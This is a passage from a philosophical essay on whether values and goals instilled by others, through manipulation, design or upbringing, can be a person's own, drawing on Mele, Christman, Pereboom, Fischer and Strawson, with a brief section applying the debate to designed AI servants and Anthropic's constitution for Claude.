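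The second exception matters for (d). If Ines had always loved birds and long days outdoors, and only a horror of committee work kept her from the marsh, her old attitudes support the new goal and Mele wouldn't say she is compelled to have it. He would say so if nothing in her life had inclined her towards wetlands. This seems a sensible way to divide the cases, but the verdict then depends on how much the old Ines would have welcomed the result, which may be hard to establish about anyone.

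In (c), the adviser mentions herons when Ines is cheerful, which builds an association she never gets to evaluate. The adviser also dwells on the drawbacks of the other projects, which gives her real considerations that she does evaluate, though the selection is lopsided. Only the mentions of herons are a clear case of bypassing. Ines probably isn't stuck with her goal, since she might well give up the marsh if somebody showed her the two years of transcripts. So Mele's 1995 account doesn't disqualify her goal either.

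Some of these questions already arise in medicine. Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman have used a historical view to ask what patients are responsible for after deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses implanted electrodes. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* (De Marco 2019) discusses their work.

### Would she mind if she knew?

John Christman lets the person herself judge whether her values are her own. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he points out that hypnosis and subliminal messages change what people prefer to do without preventing them from doing anything, so a theory concerned only with obstacles doesn't account for them. He adds that severe enough conditioning can keep a victim's whole life coherent in the way her brainwashers intended.

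According to Weimer, Christman's original test counted a value as autonomous, roughly, if the person approved of the way it developed, or would have approved, and if her approval did not result from a lack of rationality or self-awareness. The standard of rationality is low and mainly excludes manifest inconsistencies. Christman bans no particular process because, he says, whatever process a critic names, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way, and for her it would express self-government.

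On this version, a value that passed the test stayed autonomous even if the person later wanted to be rid of it. Christman changed that in a 2007 paper. On his revised view, a value is not autonomous if the person would feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on it over time, in light of an adequate description of the processes that produced it.

Christman's later test and Mele's conditions lead to different conclusions about marsh variant (c). Suppose Ines reads the transcripts and is disgusted. She can't look at a heron without thinking of the adviser, and the marsh feels like something the adviser did to her. On Christman's test, the goal was not her own even before she found out, but Mele's conditions give no reason to say so. Christman's test seems clearly better in this case because it identifies exactly what people dislike about slow steering.

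The two views also disagree about the implant in (d), but in the opposite direction, if the adviser is thorough. Suppose the new values are foreign to everything Ines used to care about and she can't get rid of them, but she is still grateful when she learns the whole story. Mele would say that she is compelled to have the goal, but she passes the later version of Christman's test. Weimer objects that the person's present mental structure determines her answer, so it will be hard to tell psychological twins apart with this test. For example, if Ann would thank a dean who had made her so productive, Beth would too.

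Christman saw this danger in a similar proposal by Robert Young, which requires only that we still identify with our desires once we know how we were socialised. He noted that strong enough conditioning could manipulate that identification too. His own safeguards are rationality and self-awareness, but Beth could be rational, and she would know how she was changed once someone told her about the brainwashers. We could instead ask whether Beth would have objected the day before, as she certainly would have. But this test would let anyone's earlier self veto a later change, and many people who are now religious, or happily divorced, would once have been horrified by what would change them. It is hard to see how any version of the test could reject the values the dean had implanted in Beth without also rejecting some honest changes of heart.

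*The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, a paper on neurotechnology, combines the two ideas. It locates the threat to mental integrity in interventions that bypass rational capacities in ways that reliably lead to alienation from one's own mental states. Requiring both bypassing and alienation excludes trivial cases like Carl's urge, but it also excludes the thorough adviser, which has made sure that no alienation follows.

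### People with no past

The view that history matters raises the question of what to say about imaginary beings who have none, whom philosophers call instant agents. Mele's Athena comes into existence by magic as an adult, with a full set of beliefs, desires and values and the ability to shed any of them. Mele thinks that, if she is possible, she could possess her values autonomously in her first moment. Donald Davidson would have denied that she has any thoughts, because he held that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's past.

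Mele's minutelings avoid Davidson's worry. Their makers grow cloned human bodies for years, keeping them unconscious and exercising their muscles. They then give each body a copy of a real person's complete psychological profile, including false memories that match the person's real ones. Only then does the minuteling exist as a person, and he can live for no more than a minute. Mele puts a minuteling and the normal adult with the same profile in identical situations, where each must make a morally serious decision at once. He is agnostic about whether the minuteling is responsible for what he decides.

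These cases seem to threaten historical theories, because if Athena's values are her own, then having a past can't be necessary. Mele replies that a historical requirement can be positive, meaning that the person must have a history of the right sort, or negative, meaning only that she must not have a history of the wrong sort. His four clauses state a negative requirement, and Athena meets it because no manipulator has ever overwritten her values. Adding that the person must have acted at least once before would make the requirement positive, but Mele thinks this addition tells us very little about responsibility.

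John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a much richer positive requirement, which they explain in terms of ownership. A person makes the mechanism behind his actions his own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, he must see himself as an agent whose choices affect the world and as a fair target for reactions like gratitude and resentment. He must also have come to these beliefs in an appropriate way, on the basis of his evidence.

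Mele tests the last part with Phil, a kind man who has long believed, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is a fair target for such reactions. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Few readers will feel that the implanted belief keeps Phil from being responsible for his good deed. Fischer and Ravizza also appeal to hypnosis and brainwashing, but those cases support only the weaker conclusion that some histories are bad.

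McKenna and Ishtiyaque Haji offer intermediate positions. McKenna has explored a minimal positive requirement, that the person have a history and that it contain no event of the kind that destroys responsibility. Haji holds that nobody needs a past, but that anyone who has one needs a past of a certain sort. For received goals, the negative version seems the more reasonable default. Most people could not give a creditable history of their love of chess or of their home town, and it would be strange to require one before calling that love their own.

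### Only sudden reversals?

Robert Hartman objects that Mele's condition is designed for radical reversals and applies to nothing else. He also asks what unites its clauses. Mele lists facts about Sally that together excuse her, such as how good her character was and that she had helped to form it, but doesn't explain why they should excuse her.

Mele imagines Mike, a little rascal whose values manipulators replace overnight with those of Mickey, a very nice boy. The next day Mike is kind to a playmate he would otherwise have treated unkindly. Mele is strongly inclined to say that Mike isn't responsible for this kindness, but he can't appeal to his four clauses, because a small child has no long-standing system of values for which he is responsible. McKenna thinks it can't matter how Mike got his values, since the values any child starts with are dumb luck. Mele replies that if manipulators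 made Mickey nasty overnight, it would seem unfair to blame him, partly because Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted to them. He had some control over what he was like, even if not enough to make him responsible for it.

This answer suggests what the four clauses have in common. The manipulators not only added a value but also overwrote something the person had helped to make, and the more the person had contributed, the worse the overwriting looks. Mele doesn't state this as a principle, but it would cover Sally, Beth and Mickey, and would help explain why people find it hard to judge a minuteling, who never had anything to overwrite.

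If that is right, it is natural to treat the effect of history as a matter of degree. This fits Cyr's view that freedom comes in degrees, on which Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript but less so than Ann. He objects that Mele's view may need a sharp cutoff. He imagines a series of cases that starts with Carl's subliminal snack and raises, step by step, the chance that the message will succeed, until Carl is as much under the manipulator's control as Beth was under the brainwashers'. Mele holds Carl responsible at the start of the series and not at the end, but has not said what happens in between. Cyr thinks that Carl's control, and with it his responsibility, shrinks gradually.

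Cyr makes a similar point about recovery. Mele continues Beth's story for a year, in a version where the manipulation left what she valued most untouched. By the end of that year she has embraced her implanted values on reflection, as part of a package that supports what she always valued most, and has become responsible for acting on them. Cyr asks why she couldn't have embraced them on the first morning. One answer is that she had no experience then of the life she was embracing, whereas after a year she has some idea what twelve-hour days are like. That answer fits Cyr's own view, in which Beth gradually regains her standing by reflecting on her values and shaping them.

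Ownership probably comes in degrees for the same reasons. If so, Ines's goal concerning the marsh in (c) is partly her own, and becomes more so if she keeps examining it after the steering stops. This verdict is more believable than a flat yes or no, and it can't be reached from the four clauses.

### Keeping control afterwards

A value that a person acquired freely can later stop being her own. The addiction specialist Alice chose her addiction freely and then couldn't end it. Weimer thinks that requiring people to be able to shed their values demands too much, because Luther could not have abandoned his convictions at the Diet of Worms, and they were still his own. Mele's condition, which Alice fails, fits Luther but demands too little. Weimer imagines a second addict with exceptional willpower, who meets the condition because she could quit as soon as she judged it best. She is still as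 stuck as Alice, because the drug makes her think only about the present high or the next one, so she can no longer consider whether to quit.

Suppose that on the evening before his appearance, Luther had seen reliable proof that a generation earlier a rebellious translator had inserted the passages he relied on. If he could not take this in, or could not change his views in response, his firmness looks less like autonomy. Weimer therefore proposes that to hold a value autonomously, a person must remain disposed and able to review it in light of new and relevant evidence, and able to give it up if she then rationally judges that best.

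A careful adviser could make its implant in (d) satisfy this condition. If the sea rose, Ines would notice, think it over and give up the marsh. Weimer would still not call the goal fully her own, because he means the condition to supplement an account of origins. Mele's Mabel is a more extreme case. She can immediately undo any mental change that manipulators cause, so she is plausibly responsible for what she does whatever her past, since she keeps only what she chooses to keep. But her power is useful only if she still has some value that would move her to use it, and manipulators could remove that value too. Clause 4(a) therefore discounts an ability to do otherwise that rests entirely on implanted values. Ines can give up the marsh because of the tides, but she can't give it up in order to teach if her wish to teach was among the things the adviser removed that night.

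## Agents designed from the start, and whether a designer differs from blind causes

In (e), the Proposer arranges Ines's genes and circumstances before she exists and then leaves her alone for fifty years. If the trouble with (d) is that the implant overwrote values she had helped to make, (e) should not have this problem, because Ines had no earlier values to overwrite. Yet many people feel that her love of the marsh is less her own if someone planned it than if the same genes and childhood had come about by chance. Philosophers have mostly examined this feeling through cases about moral responsibility.

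### Diana and Ernie

The best-known case comes from Mele's book *Free Will and Luck* (2006). Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of the universe and its laws, and works out that a zygote with a certain exact constitution in a woman called Mary will become a man, Ernie, who brings the event about. She combines the atoms accordingly. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks the matter over, judges a certain act to be best and does it.

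Mele stipulates that Ernie meets every condition a compatibilist could set for responsibility. He is mentally healthy, has ideal self-control and deliberates reliably on good information. Any values he can't shed play no part in moving him to act. De Marco and Cyr compare him with Bernie, who is like Ernie except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people think Ernie is not responsible for his act, or is less responsible than Bernie.

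Mele builds what he calls the zygote argument on this case.

1. Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible for anything he does, because of how Diana made his zygote.
2. Nothing that bears on freedom or responsibility separates the making of Ernie's zygote from the making of any normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele doesn't endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about step 1. Mickelson thinks the argument is invalid as it stands and offers a different diagnosis, on which Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself in the way that freedom would require. Deterministic laws are not the reason he didn't, so if this diagnosis is right, an undetermined universe wouldn't help, and nobody could ever be free. Cyr's argument about first free acts also begins from the fact that nobody chooses their starting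 character, but it gives a reason to doubt that people must create themselves to be free.

### Professor Plum, four times

Derk Pereboom, who argues that people lack the kind of free will that responsibility requires, uses four cases, which Buckareff (2025) describes in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. In all four, Professor Plum decides for selfish reasons to murder Ms White, and kills her.

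1. Neuroscientists can change Plum's brain states by remote control. Just before he starts to reason about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. Without the button he would not have been selfish enough.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, though not always. They never touch him afterwards, and his selfish reasons cause him to kill White.
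3. No scientists are involved. Strict training at home and in his community made Plum just as selfish, with the same result.
4. Plum is an ordinary human being in a deterministic world, and he kills White for selfish reasons.

Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed in all four cases. His decision comes from his character, his higher-order attitudes support the desire he acts on, he responds to a range of reasons, and he can grasp moral reasons and control himself in light of them. Pereboom then argues that no difference between neighbouring cases could explain why Plum is responsible in one and not in the next. Most readers excuse the Plum whose brain the scientists adjust by remote control, so he concludes that they should also excuse the ordinary Plum. He thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's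 control determine his decision.

Ernie and Plum are the victims in the manipulation argument against compatibilism, which also applies to ownership. If Diana's plan means that Ernie's aim is not his own, and Ernie doesn't differ in any relevant way from Bernie, then Bernie's aim is not his own either. By the same reasoning, if the marsh is not Ines's own goal in (e), no determined person has goals of their own.

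Philosophers follow Michael McKenna in calling it a hard-line reply to accept that the victim is responsible. Those who give a soft-line reply deny this and name a relevant difference between him and ordinary people. De Marco and Cyr note that defenders of a soft line on some cases often take the hard line on others. They also report a general worry that whatever condition a soft-line reply adds, the critic can describe a new victim who meets it.

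People's judgments about these cases may not depend on determinism. Suppose there is a small chance that a victim of manipulation will faint just before she decides. Her decision is then undetermined, but she seems no more responsible than before. Mele and others use such variants to argue that manipulation is a problem both for compatibilists and for people who think free will requires indeterminism.

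### Starting from the ordinary person

McKenna's hard-line reply takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order, beginning with the ordinary Plum. An open-minded person who hasn't yet settled whether determinism excludes responsibility has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should be undecided about him. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should also be undecided about every earlier case, including the one in which neuroscientists control Plum by pressing a button. McKenna adds that our intuitions developed along with our ordinary practices, so we should expect them to be unsteady about cases as unusual as remote control.

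Fischer does something similar with Mele's Ernie case in *The Zygote Argument remixed*. John and Mary don't want a child, but their contraception fails and they have a baby, whom they name Ernie. Thirty years later he performs the same act as Mele's Ernie. Whether his parents wanted him surely has nothing to do with his responsibility for it. Fischer then adds intentions one at a time. The couple want a baby, then a particular kind of baby, and finally they choose the moment of intercourse because they believe this will make their son perform that act. None of these intentions seems to affect his responsibility, and Fischer can't see why it should matter if a goddess has them instead of a couple.

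Fischer tells another story to the same effect. Mary spends the night at a fertility clinic that is short of zygotes. If a random-number generator shows a 1, a robot without any mental states places a zygote in her, and if it shows a 2, another woman gets it. It shows a 1, and the zygote becomes Ernie, whose life follows deterministically from there. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana, who has detailed plans for Ernie's future, and sees no difference in Ernie.

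Fischer claims only a stalemate. If we begin with Diana, Ernie looks unfree and so do the rest of us, but if we begin with John and Mary, nobody looks unfree. He compares this to scepticism, where we can start either from our inability to rule out being brains in vats or from the plain fact that we have hands.

One difference between Diana and the parents is easy to miss in Fischer's stories. John and Mary believe that their timing will settle what their son does, but they do not know how, and if they had wanted a son who did something else, their belief would not have produced him. Diana does control the outcome, because she would have made a different zygote if she had wanted a different event. So a defender of the zygote argument can accept everything Fischer says about John and Mary and still say that Diana has a kind of power over Ernie that his parents lacked. The fertility clinic is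 a better example for Fischer, since Diana only places a zygote that already exists, and a random process could have put the same one there.

The hard line is much easier to accept about ownership than about blame. Most readers find it harsh to hold the programmed Plum fully to blame for a murder that other people arranged. Calling the marsh Ines's own in (e) harms nobody and doesn't excuse anything the Proposer did.

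### Why bypassing cannot explain Ernie

A bypassing view can't explain Ernie's case, although it seemed to explain what happened to Sally, the gentle woman whom psychologists turned into a killer overnight. When Diana designed Ernie, he had no capacities for assessing values that she could bypass. They developed later, in the normal way, and he uses them just as Bernie does.

Ernie received his genes without assessing them, as everyone does. If this sort of bypassing made a person's values alien, Bernie's would be alien too. Someone who relies on bypassing therefore has to accept that Ernie is as responsible as Bernie, or explain the difference some other way. Fischer accepts that they are equally responsible. He thinks Ernie is responsible and Sally is not, and Mele thinks this combination may be right.

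Buckareff's soft line stops even earlier. He argues that the neuroscientists with the button deprive Plum of more than freedom, because what Plum does is no longer his own intentional action. He compares this to a case where a neurophysiologist reads someone's intentions and then moves that person's body to match. Another agent's decision comes between the intention and the movement, and most philosophers of action agree that the person whose body moves hasn't acted. Buckareff applies this account only to direct manipulation. Diana is no longer involved when Ernie deliberates, and nobody else's decision comes between his reasons and his act.

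### Whether the planning matters

On the remaining soft line, the victim is less responsible because he is subject to the will of another agent, the manipulator. De Marco and Cyr examine several attempts to say precisely what this means.

Gideon Yaffe considers someone whose captor keeps him in a dark room from early childhood to make him docile towards a monarch. He compares this prisoner to an unlucky person who grows up in the same conditions by accident. If the unlucky person becomes less docile, nothing corrects him, but if the prisoner does, the captor makes him docile again. Yaffe concludes that a manipulator leaves the victim fewer possible lives than blind causes would.

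This fits the slow steering in (c) well. If Ines had shown a sudden enthusiasm for teaching in the second year, the adviser would have found more drawbacks to mention. It fits Ernie less well. De Marco and Cyr call a manipulator "online" if she keeps watching and is ready and able to intervene again. They point out that Diana could die right after making the zygote without changing anyone's verdict on Ernie. A manipulator's readiness to intervene also isn't enough to excuse the victim. Harry Frankfurt described a neuroscientist who secretly monitors a person's brain and will step in if he is about to make a choice the neuroscientist doesn't want. The person makes the wanted choice unprompted, and many philosophers think he is fully responsible for it.

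Robyn Repko Waller's proposal can cover Ernie's case. She holds that people deserve less praise or blame for an act if another agent effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless they got that agent to do so. De Marco and Cyr reply that this also covers a man who eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggested it. He may be very slightly less to blame, but most people think Ernie is much less responsible than Bernie, and Waller's condition doesn't explain why Ernie's responsibility should be reduced so much more. Applied to goals, the condition would count against every successful recommendation, including the adviser's honest case for the marsh in (a) if the adviser hoped Ines would accept it.

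Marcela Herdova says that Ernie is Diana's tool, and she lists the features that together make him one. Diana secretly ensures that Ernie acts as he does, without his consent, and has a stake in it. He would not have existed without her plan, and if she had wanted him to do something else, he would have done that. He has no comparable influence over her. The more of these features are present, the more Ernie is a tool. Herdova's account probably best describes what bothers people about Diana.

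But two kinds of case suggest that a manipulator's plan matters less than it seems to. One is the case of Natalie, whom an electromagnetic storm changes overnight as the psychologists changed Sally. She wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. Most people who excuse Sally also excuse Natalie, though no one planned the change in her. Defenders of the manipulator-focused approach often accept that Natalie is responsible, which seems a serious drawback in a theory meant to respect people's reactions.

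In the other kind of case, the plan goes wrong. De Marco and Cyr imagine psychologists who mean to change a woman called Hallie but go to the wrong address and change Sally instead. They also suppose that the psychologists wanted their target to bake a pie for a neighbour but mistakenly made her a murderer. Nobody intended the murder that Sally then commits, yet she seems just as blameless as in the original story.

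We can run the same test on goals. Suppose the adviser in (d) had been trying to give Ines a love of chess, and a slip left her wanting the marsh. The mistake would not make the goal any more her own. In (e), suppose the Proposer was aiming for a pianist but misread one gene, and Ines came to love the marsh instead. If a designer's intention could make a goal alien, this Ines would own her love of the marsh and an Ines designed to love it would not, even if their lives were the same in every detail, which is very hard to believe.

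Removing the planner affects (d) and (e) differently, though. If a storm does to Ines what the adviser did in (d), she has still lost fifty years' worth of values in one night, and something is still wrong. If chance does what the Proposer did in (e), she is simply a woman who was born, grew up and became fond of a marsh. Whatever is troubling about (e) must therefore lie in her relation to the Proposer, since nothing else about her is unusual. Stephen Kearns makes a similar point as a dilemma for defenders of the zygote argument. If the manipulation itself undermines responsibility, ordinary people differ from its victims, and step 2 is false. If it doesn't, there should be cases without manipulation in which determined people intuitively lack responsibility, but Kearns's own examples don't produce that reaction.

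Pereboom answers the appeal to the manipulator by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into being by chance, with no designer. He thinks Plum would still lack responsibility. Xiaofei Liu imagines a Plum who grows up among random radio signals that shape his character, and argues that this Plum is as responsible as any causally determined person. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, replies that the answer depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly turn a man who could never have wanted to kill White into one who does, he is like Natalie and unlike the rest of us. If they are just one of the many influences that form his character from the beginning, it is much harder to say what sets him apart. This view agrees with the verdicts on the marsh.

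### Why the feeling persists

If the planning makes so little difference, people may think it matters because they are angry with the manipulator and wrongly infer that the victim isn't responsible. Mele tests this suggestion by supposing that Diana is insane and so not responsible for anything. Even then, the intuition that Ernie isn't responsible doesn't obviously go away.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post on AI safety, offers another explanation. When people ask who is behind an act, they trace its causes back to someone's free will, which they imagine to be uncaused. For Bernie's act, they stop at Bernie, but for Ernie's they continue back to Diana, so the act seems to be hers, done through him. The post argues that this picture is incoherent, because everyone's deepest desires have earlier causes. If that is right, the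 difference between Ernie and Bernie comes from where people stop tracing the causes.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that relations between agents are unimportant. Being under someone's power is different from being subject to the weather, even for a person who always does what she wants. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett (2015) argues that indoctrination takes away a form of freedom he calls social autonomy, which determinism leaves intact. He also argues that the loss of social autonomy explains what goes wrong in the fanciful manipulation cases. Someone who agrees can say that the Proposer's power over Ines is a defect in her situation.

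Fischer's proposal that reactions to manipulated agents track their autonomy would also explain the feeling. In *What Moral Responsibility is Not*, he says autonomy and responsibility both involve identifying with the sources of one's actions, but autonomy requires a more robust kind of identification. On this account, Ernie may deserve all the blame for what he does and still not govern himself.

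Fischer's suggestion makes it easier to accept that Ernie is responsible, but the comparison with Bernie raises the same problem about ownership. If Ernie's autonomy is defective because of anything in him, Bernie has the same defect. If it is defective only because of Diana, then two men with identical thoughts and an identical upbringing differ in how far their aims are their own, and the botched designs count against that. It seems better to conclude that Ines owns her goal in (e) as fully as an undesigned person would. This is the hard line on original design, and it is compatible with the historical verdict on (d), where a particular person lost particular values.

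Even if a goal is the victim's own, that doesn't settle what the designer may do with it. Patrick Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill a man called Jones for selfish reasons, and then blames Ernie for it. God's blame seems outrageous, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy at all. Matt King replies that this would make it equally wrong for anyone else to blame Ernie, and so doesn't explain why God's blame is especially objectionable. If King is right, designers can lose the standing to say certain things about people they have designed, even when those things are true. The Proposer in (e) is in a similar position. If anyone complains about the arrangement, Ines's sister could truthfully reply "But she loves the marsh", and it would be a good answer, but it is a poor one from the Proposer, who chose that Ines would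 love it.

### Servants built to enjoy serving

The hard line on Ernie also appears in the debate over artificial servants. Steve Petersen defends building such servants in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) and *Designing People to Serve* (2012). He supposes that engineers could one day build a person, in the full moral sense, who loves doing laundry. Enslaving an existing person thwarts what she wants, but this servant would be doing what it most wants to do. Petersen thinks that building it could be permissible, and that the desire engineers gave it would be as much its own as the desires we get from genes and upbringing are ours.

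Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe a conscious space probe built to delight in a suicidal mission into the sun in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They object that a being with humanlike moral standing should value its own life properly, and the probe doesn't. They want designers to give such beings self-respect and the freedom to explore other values, including ones the designers don't share. Their objection applies even if the probe's wish is entirely its own, since people can wholeheartedly hold goals that undervalue themselves. Adam Bales goes further in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), arguing that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

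The comparison with Ines supports Petersen on one point. If her love of marshes can be her own even though it was planned, a servant's love of laundry can't fail to be its own merely because somebody planned it. But Ines can also question her love of marshes. Weimer's condition for holding a value autonomously is that a person can review it in light of new evidence and give it up, and a servant might fail that condition. If its makers ensured that it could never seriously consider any other life, the defect would be in how it holds the goal, and would remain even if a storm had built the servant by chance.

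Unlike Diana, the makers of AI systems can't predict a system's behaviour thirty years ahead, so they train it, test it and train it again. That makes them online manipulators in De Marco and Cyr's sense, closer to Yaffe's captor than to Diana, who acts once and leaves. Early training resembles (e), or perhaps an upbringing, since there is no settled character yet to replace. Retraining a system that already had values it had reflected on would be closer to (d). It is an open question whether any present system has values in the relevant sense, or any moral status.

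In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a constitution that describes the character it wants Claude to have and that it uses in training. The company hopes that this training is compatible with Claude's choices being Claude's own. It reasons that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and that Claude can at least have the freedom of its actions and attitudes being a coherent, rational and endorsed expression of what it is. This is close to Frankfurt's position because it bases ownership on endorsement and coherence rather than origins, and it is open to the objection that a thorough enough maker could install the endorsement too. Anthropic partly concedes this point in the constitution, acknowledging that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it has got things right.

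A designer is right to make that concession, and it doesn't withdraw the hope, because an aim can be someone's own even if her approval of it doesn't prove that it was a good aim to give her. A harder issue for the hope is that Anthropic also asks Claude in the constitution not to undermine appropriate human oversight, which includes letting people correct and retrain it. Anthropic asks this because training is imperfect and a model could have flawed values without knowing it. Claude's makers therefore keep a power over its values that Diana no longer used over Ernie's once she had made the zygote.

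## Upbringing and indoctrination: goals everyone receives from others

Parents also watch how a child is turning out for about eighteen years, and step in when they don't like it. This makes them "online" in De Marco and Cyr's sense, as Yaffe's captor is. Yet hardly anyone thinks that an ordinary childhood leaves a person with no goals of her own. The argument from ubiquity relies on this point to defend received goals in general.

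1. Everyone's first values come from other people.
2. People form their later values on the basis of their earlier ones.
3. So if a value that came from others could never be one's own, nobody would have any values of their own.
4. Some people do have values of their own.
5. So a value can come from others and still be one's own.

### Where first values come from

Copp argues for the first premise. He takes a person's values to be the stable concerns and policies that her self-esteem depends on. To value friendship, she needs the concept of friendship, a settled policy of pursuing it, and a tendency to think worse of herself when she neglects her friends. He thinks people who had never lived in a society and shared no norms or traditions would be too busy securing food and shelter to acquire much of this. He allows for exceptions, and compares his claim to the statement that fish eggs develop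 into fish, which is true even though predators eat most of the eggs.

Teenagers often share their parents' religion and political party. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2020 covered 1,811 pairs of one American teenager aged 13 to 17 and one parent. Among Catholic parents, 81% had a teenager who also identified as Catholic, and 86% of parents with no religion had a teenager with none. For mainline Protestants the figure was only 55%. *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (1968), by Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi, used 1965 interviews with a national sample of 1,669 American high-school seniors and, separately, with their parents. It reported a correlation of 0.47 between parents and children in party identification, and weaker ones on particular issues.

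Most of these teenagers still lived at home, so the figures probably overstate how much they would resemble their parents at forty. The survey also can't separate the effects of teaching from those of genes or a shared neighbourhood. This hardly matters for the ubiquity argument, since a boy who leaves his parents' church usually does so with ideas he got from friends or books. Genes are a better counterexample, because babies differ in temperament before anyone has taught them anything. But a child doesn't choose her temperament either, so this doesn't help anyone who thinks a value must start with the person herself.

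### Why nobody can start from nothing

The second premise is easier to resist. Perhaps a child's values are not her own, but an adult can examine them, reject some and choose others, and the chosen ones are hers. Galen Strawson's *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) gives an argument about moral responsibility that, applied to values, rules this out if owning a value requires having chosen it, having chosen the values behind that choice, and so on without end.

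1. What someone does for a reason depends on how she is, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in some mental respects.
3. For that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. But she can only choose by some principles of choice that she already has, such as preferences, values or ideals.
5. So she must be responsible for those principles too, and must have chosen them by still earlier ones, and so on without end.
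6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson also gives a plainer version. Heredity and early experience make us what we are at first, and we are not responsible for either. We can try to change later, but how we try and how far we succeed depend on what heredity and experience have already made of us. Changes due to chance don't make us responsible either, because nobody is responsible for chance. Strawson accepts that people change themselves, but denies that this could make them ultimately responsible for what they are like.

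The regress also applies to goals. Suppose a value is one's own only if one chose it based on values that were already one's own. In (a), Ines chose the marsh after weeks of argument, but she chose it because she cares about flooded neighbours and doesn't mind mud. She presumably learned to care about her neighbours from her parents and was born not minding mud. If she had chosen to care about her neighbours, we would have to ask which values she based that choice on.

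Anyone who keeps the requirement must therefore reject the premise that some people have values of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy gives a reason to keep that premise. We connect autonomy with legal responsibility, equal political standing and protection against paternalism, and we think most adults have all three. A sceptic can answer that we might grant people all of this for practical reasons, even if nobody's values are their own.

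That position is consistent, but Strawson's argument doesn't require us to accept it. By "true" responsibility he means a kind that would at least make sense of the idea that someone could justly suffer eternal torment in hell. We call a goal someone's own for much more modest purposes. When we let a Catholic go to mass because the faith is hers, we don't suppose that she created herself. It seems better to give up the requirement that a person must have chosen the standards she uses to make choices.

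### A self that forms by degrees

Joel Feinberg faced the same regress in his 1980 essay on the child's right to an open future, which is a right to have adults keep certain choices open for her. As he states it, a grown child must already have a self in order to determine her own life, but she can't have determined that self without an earlier one. Jenny Murdoch (2014) quotes the passage in *Re-defining an Open Future*.

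Feinberg thinks the puzzle exaggerates by assuming that a child's character is at first wholly unformed, and that it must be fully formed before she can determine anything. An infant already has some tendencies from heredity and her earliest surroundings, and parents who care about her autonomy have to respect them. So she has some "input" from the start, and it grows as her character does. At each stage, her self is a product of outside influences and of her earlier, less finished self, and it helps to make the next one.

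In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), Robert Noggle compares personal autonomy to a state's self-government, which can be lost to a foreign conqueror or to a usurper who seizes power from within. He likens addictions and implanted desires to usurpers, because they operate inside a person's head but don't come from her goals, values and beliefs. A usurper must displace a legitimate ruler, however, and Noggle answers the regress by arguing that a small child has no self yet for her first values to displace. Those values become part of the self that gradually emerges, and from then on we can ask whether any new attitude grew out of that self or overrode it.

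Copp reaches a similar result with a robot. Engineers implant a set of values in its "brain" before they turn it on. As with Ernie, there is no agent yet to manipulate, so the implanting doesn't prevent the robot from governing itself later. He contrasts this with Mr. Lonely, an unhappy man. A religious cult befriends him, and he gradually takes on its values. If the members pressure him by hinting that they might drop him, they compromise his autonomy. If nobody means to pressure him but he fails to notice how much he is changing, he is still less than fully autonomous for a while, because he could have understood and resisted. If he sees what is happening and lets it happen because he values belonging, his autonomy may be intact.

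This fits the earlier conclusion that (d) is bad because the adviser overwrote values Ines had helped to make. It also limits the ubiquity argument. Even though everyone gets their values from others, some ways of getting them may be harmful, so the adviser in (d) can't defend itself by pointing out that Ines's parents influenced her too.

Copp is probably too lenient about children, though. He says that even when socialisation involves some manipulation, children have no autonomy to undermine. That may be true of a baby, but a girl of ten has friends, grudges, a sense of fairness and a favourite subject. On Feinberg's view that the self develops gradually, she already has a good deal of self that an adult could bypass by manipulating her. Her upbringing can also damage the adult she will become.

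In *Becoming authentic*, Samuel Mortimer (2025) describes Hana, who is in her late teens and whose parents and community have always controlled her. When she reflects on her deepest values, she feels that others have imposed them on her. She could travel or go to college, but deciding by her present values would mean indirectly following her parents, and setting those values aside would leave her with no basis for deciding.

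Mortimer proposes that a self is partly made up of other people. On this view, Hana can choose authentically by thinking the matter through with friends and trusted members of her community and making the final decision herself. This is good advice, but as a theory of ownership it needs some way to distinguish these friends from her parents, who also helped to make her. Otherwise, a cult leader could claim to be part of a follower's self.

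Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, offers a solution that depends less on who is around. She adapts Strawson's regress into a dilemma. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out who she already was, and if they don't, the change isn't her own doing. Callard replies that the new values can depend on the self she is trying to become. A student who can't yet see what his teacher loves about beetles may keep turning over logs because he wants to become someone who sees it. This could help Hana if she has even a vague idea of who she wants to become. It can't explain how an infant begins to form a self, which Feinberg and Noggle explain better.

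### Teaching and indoctrination

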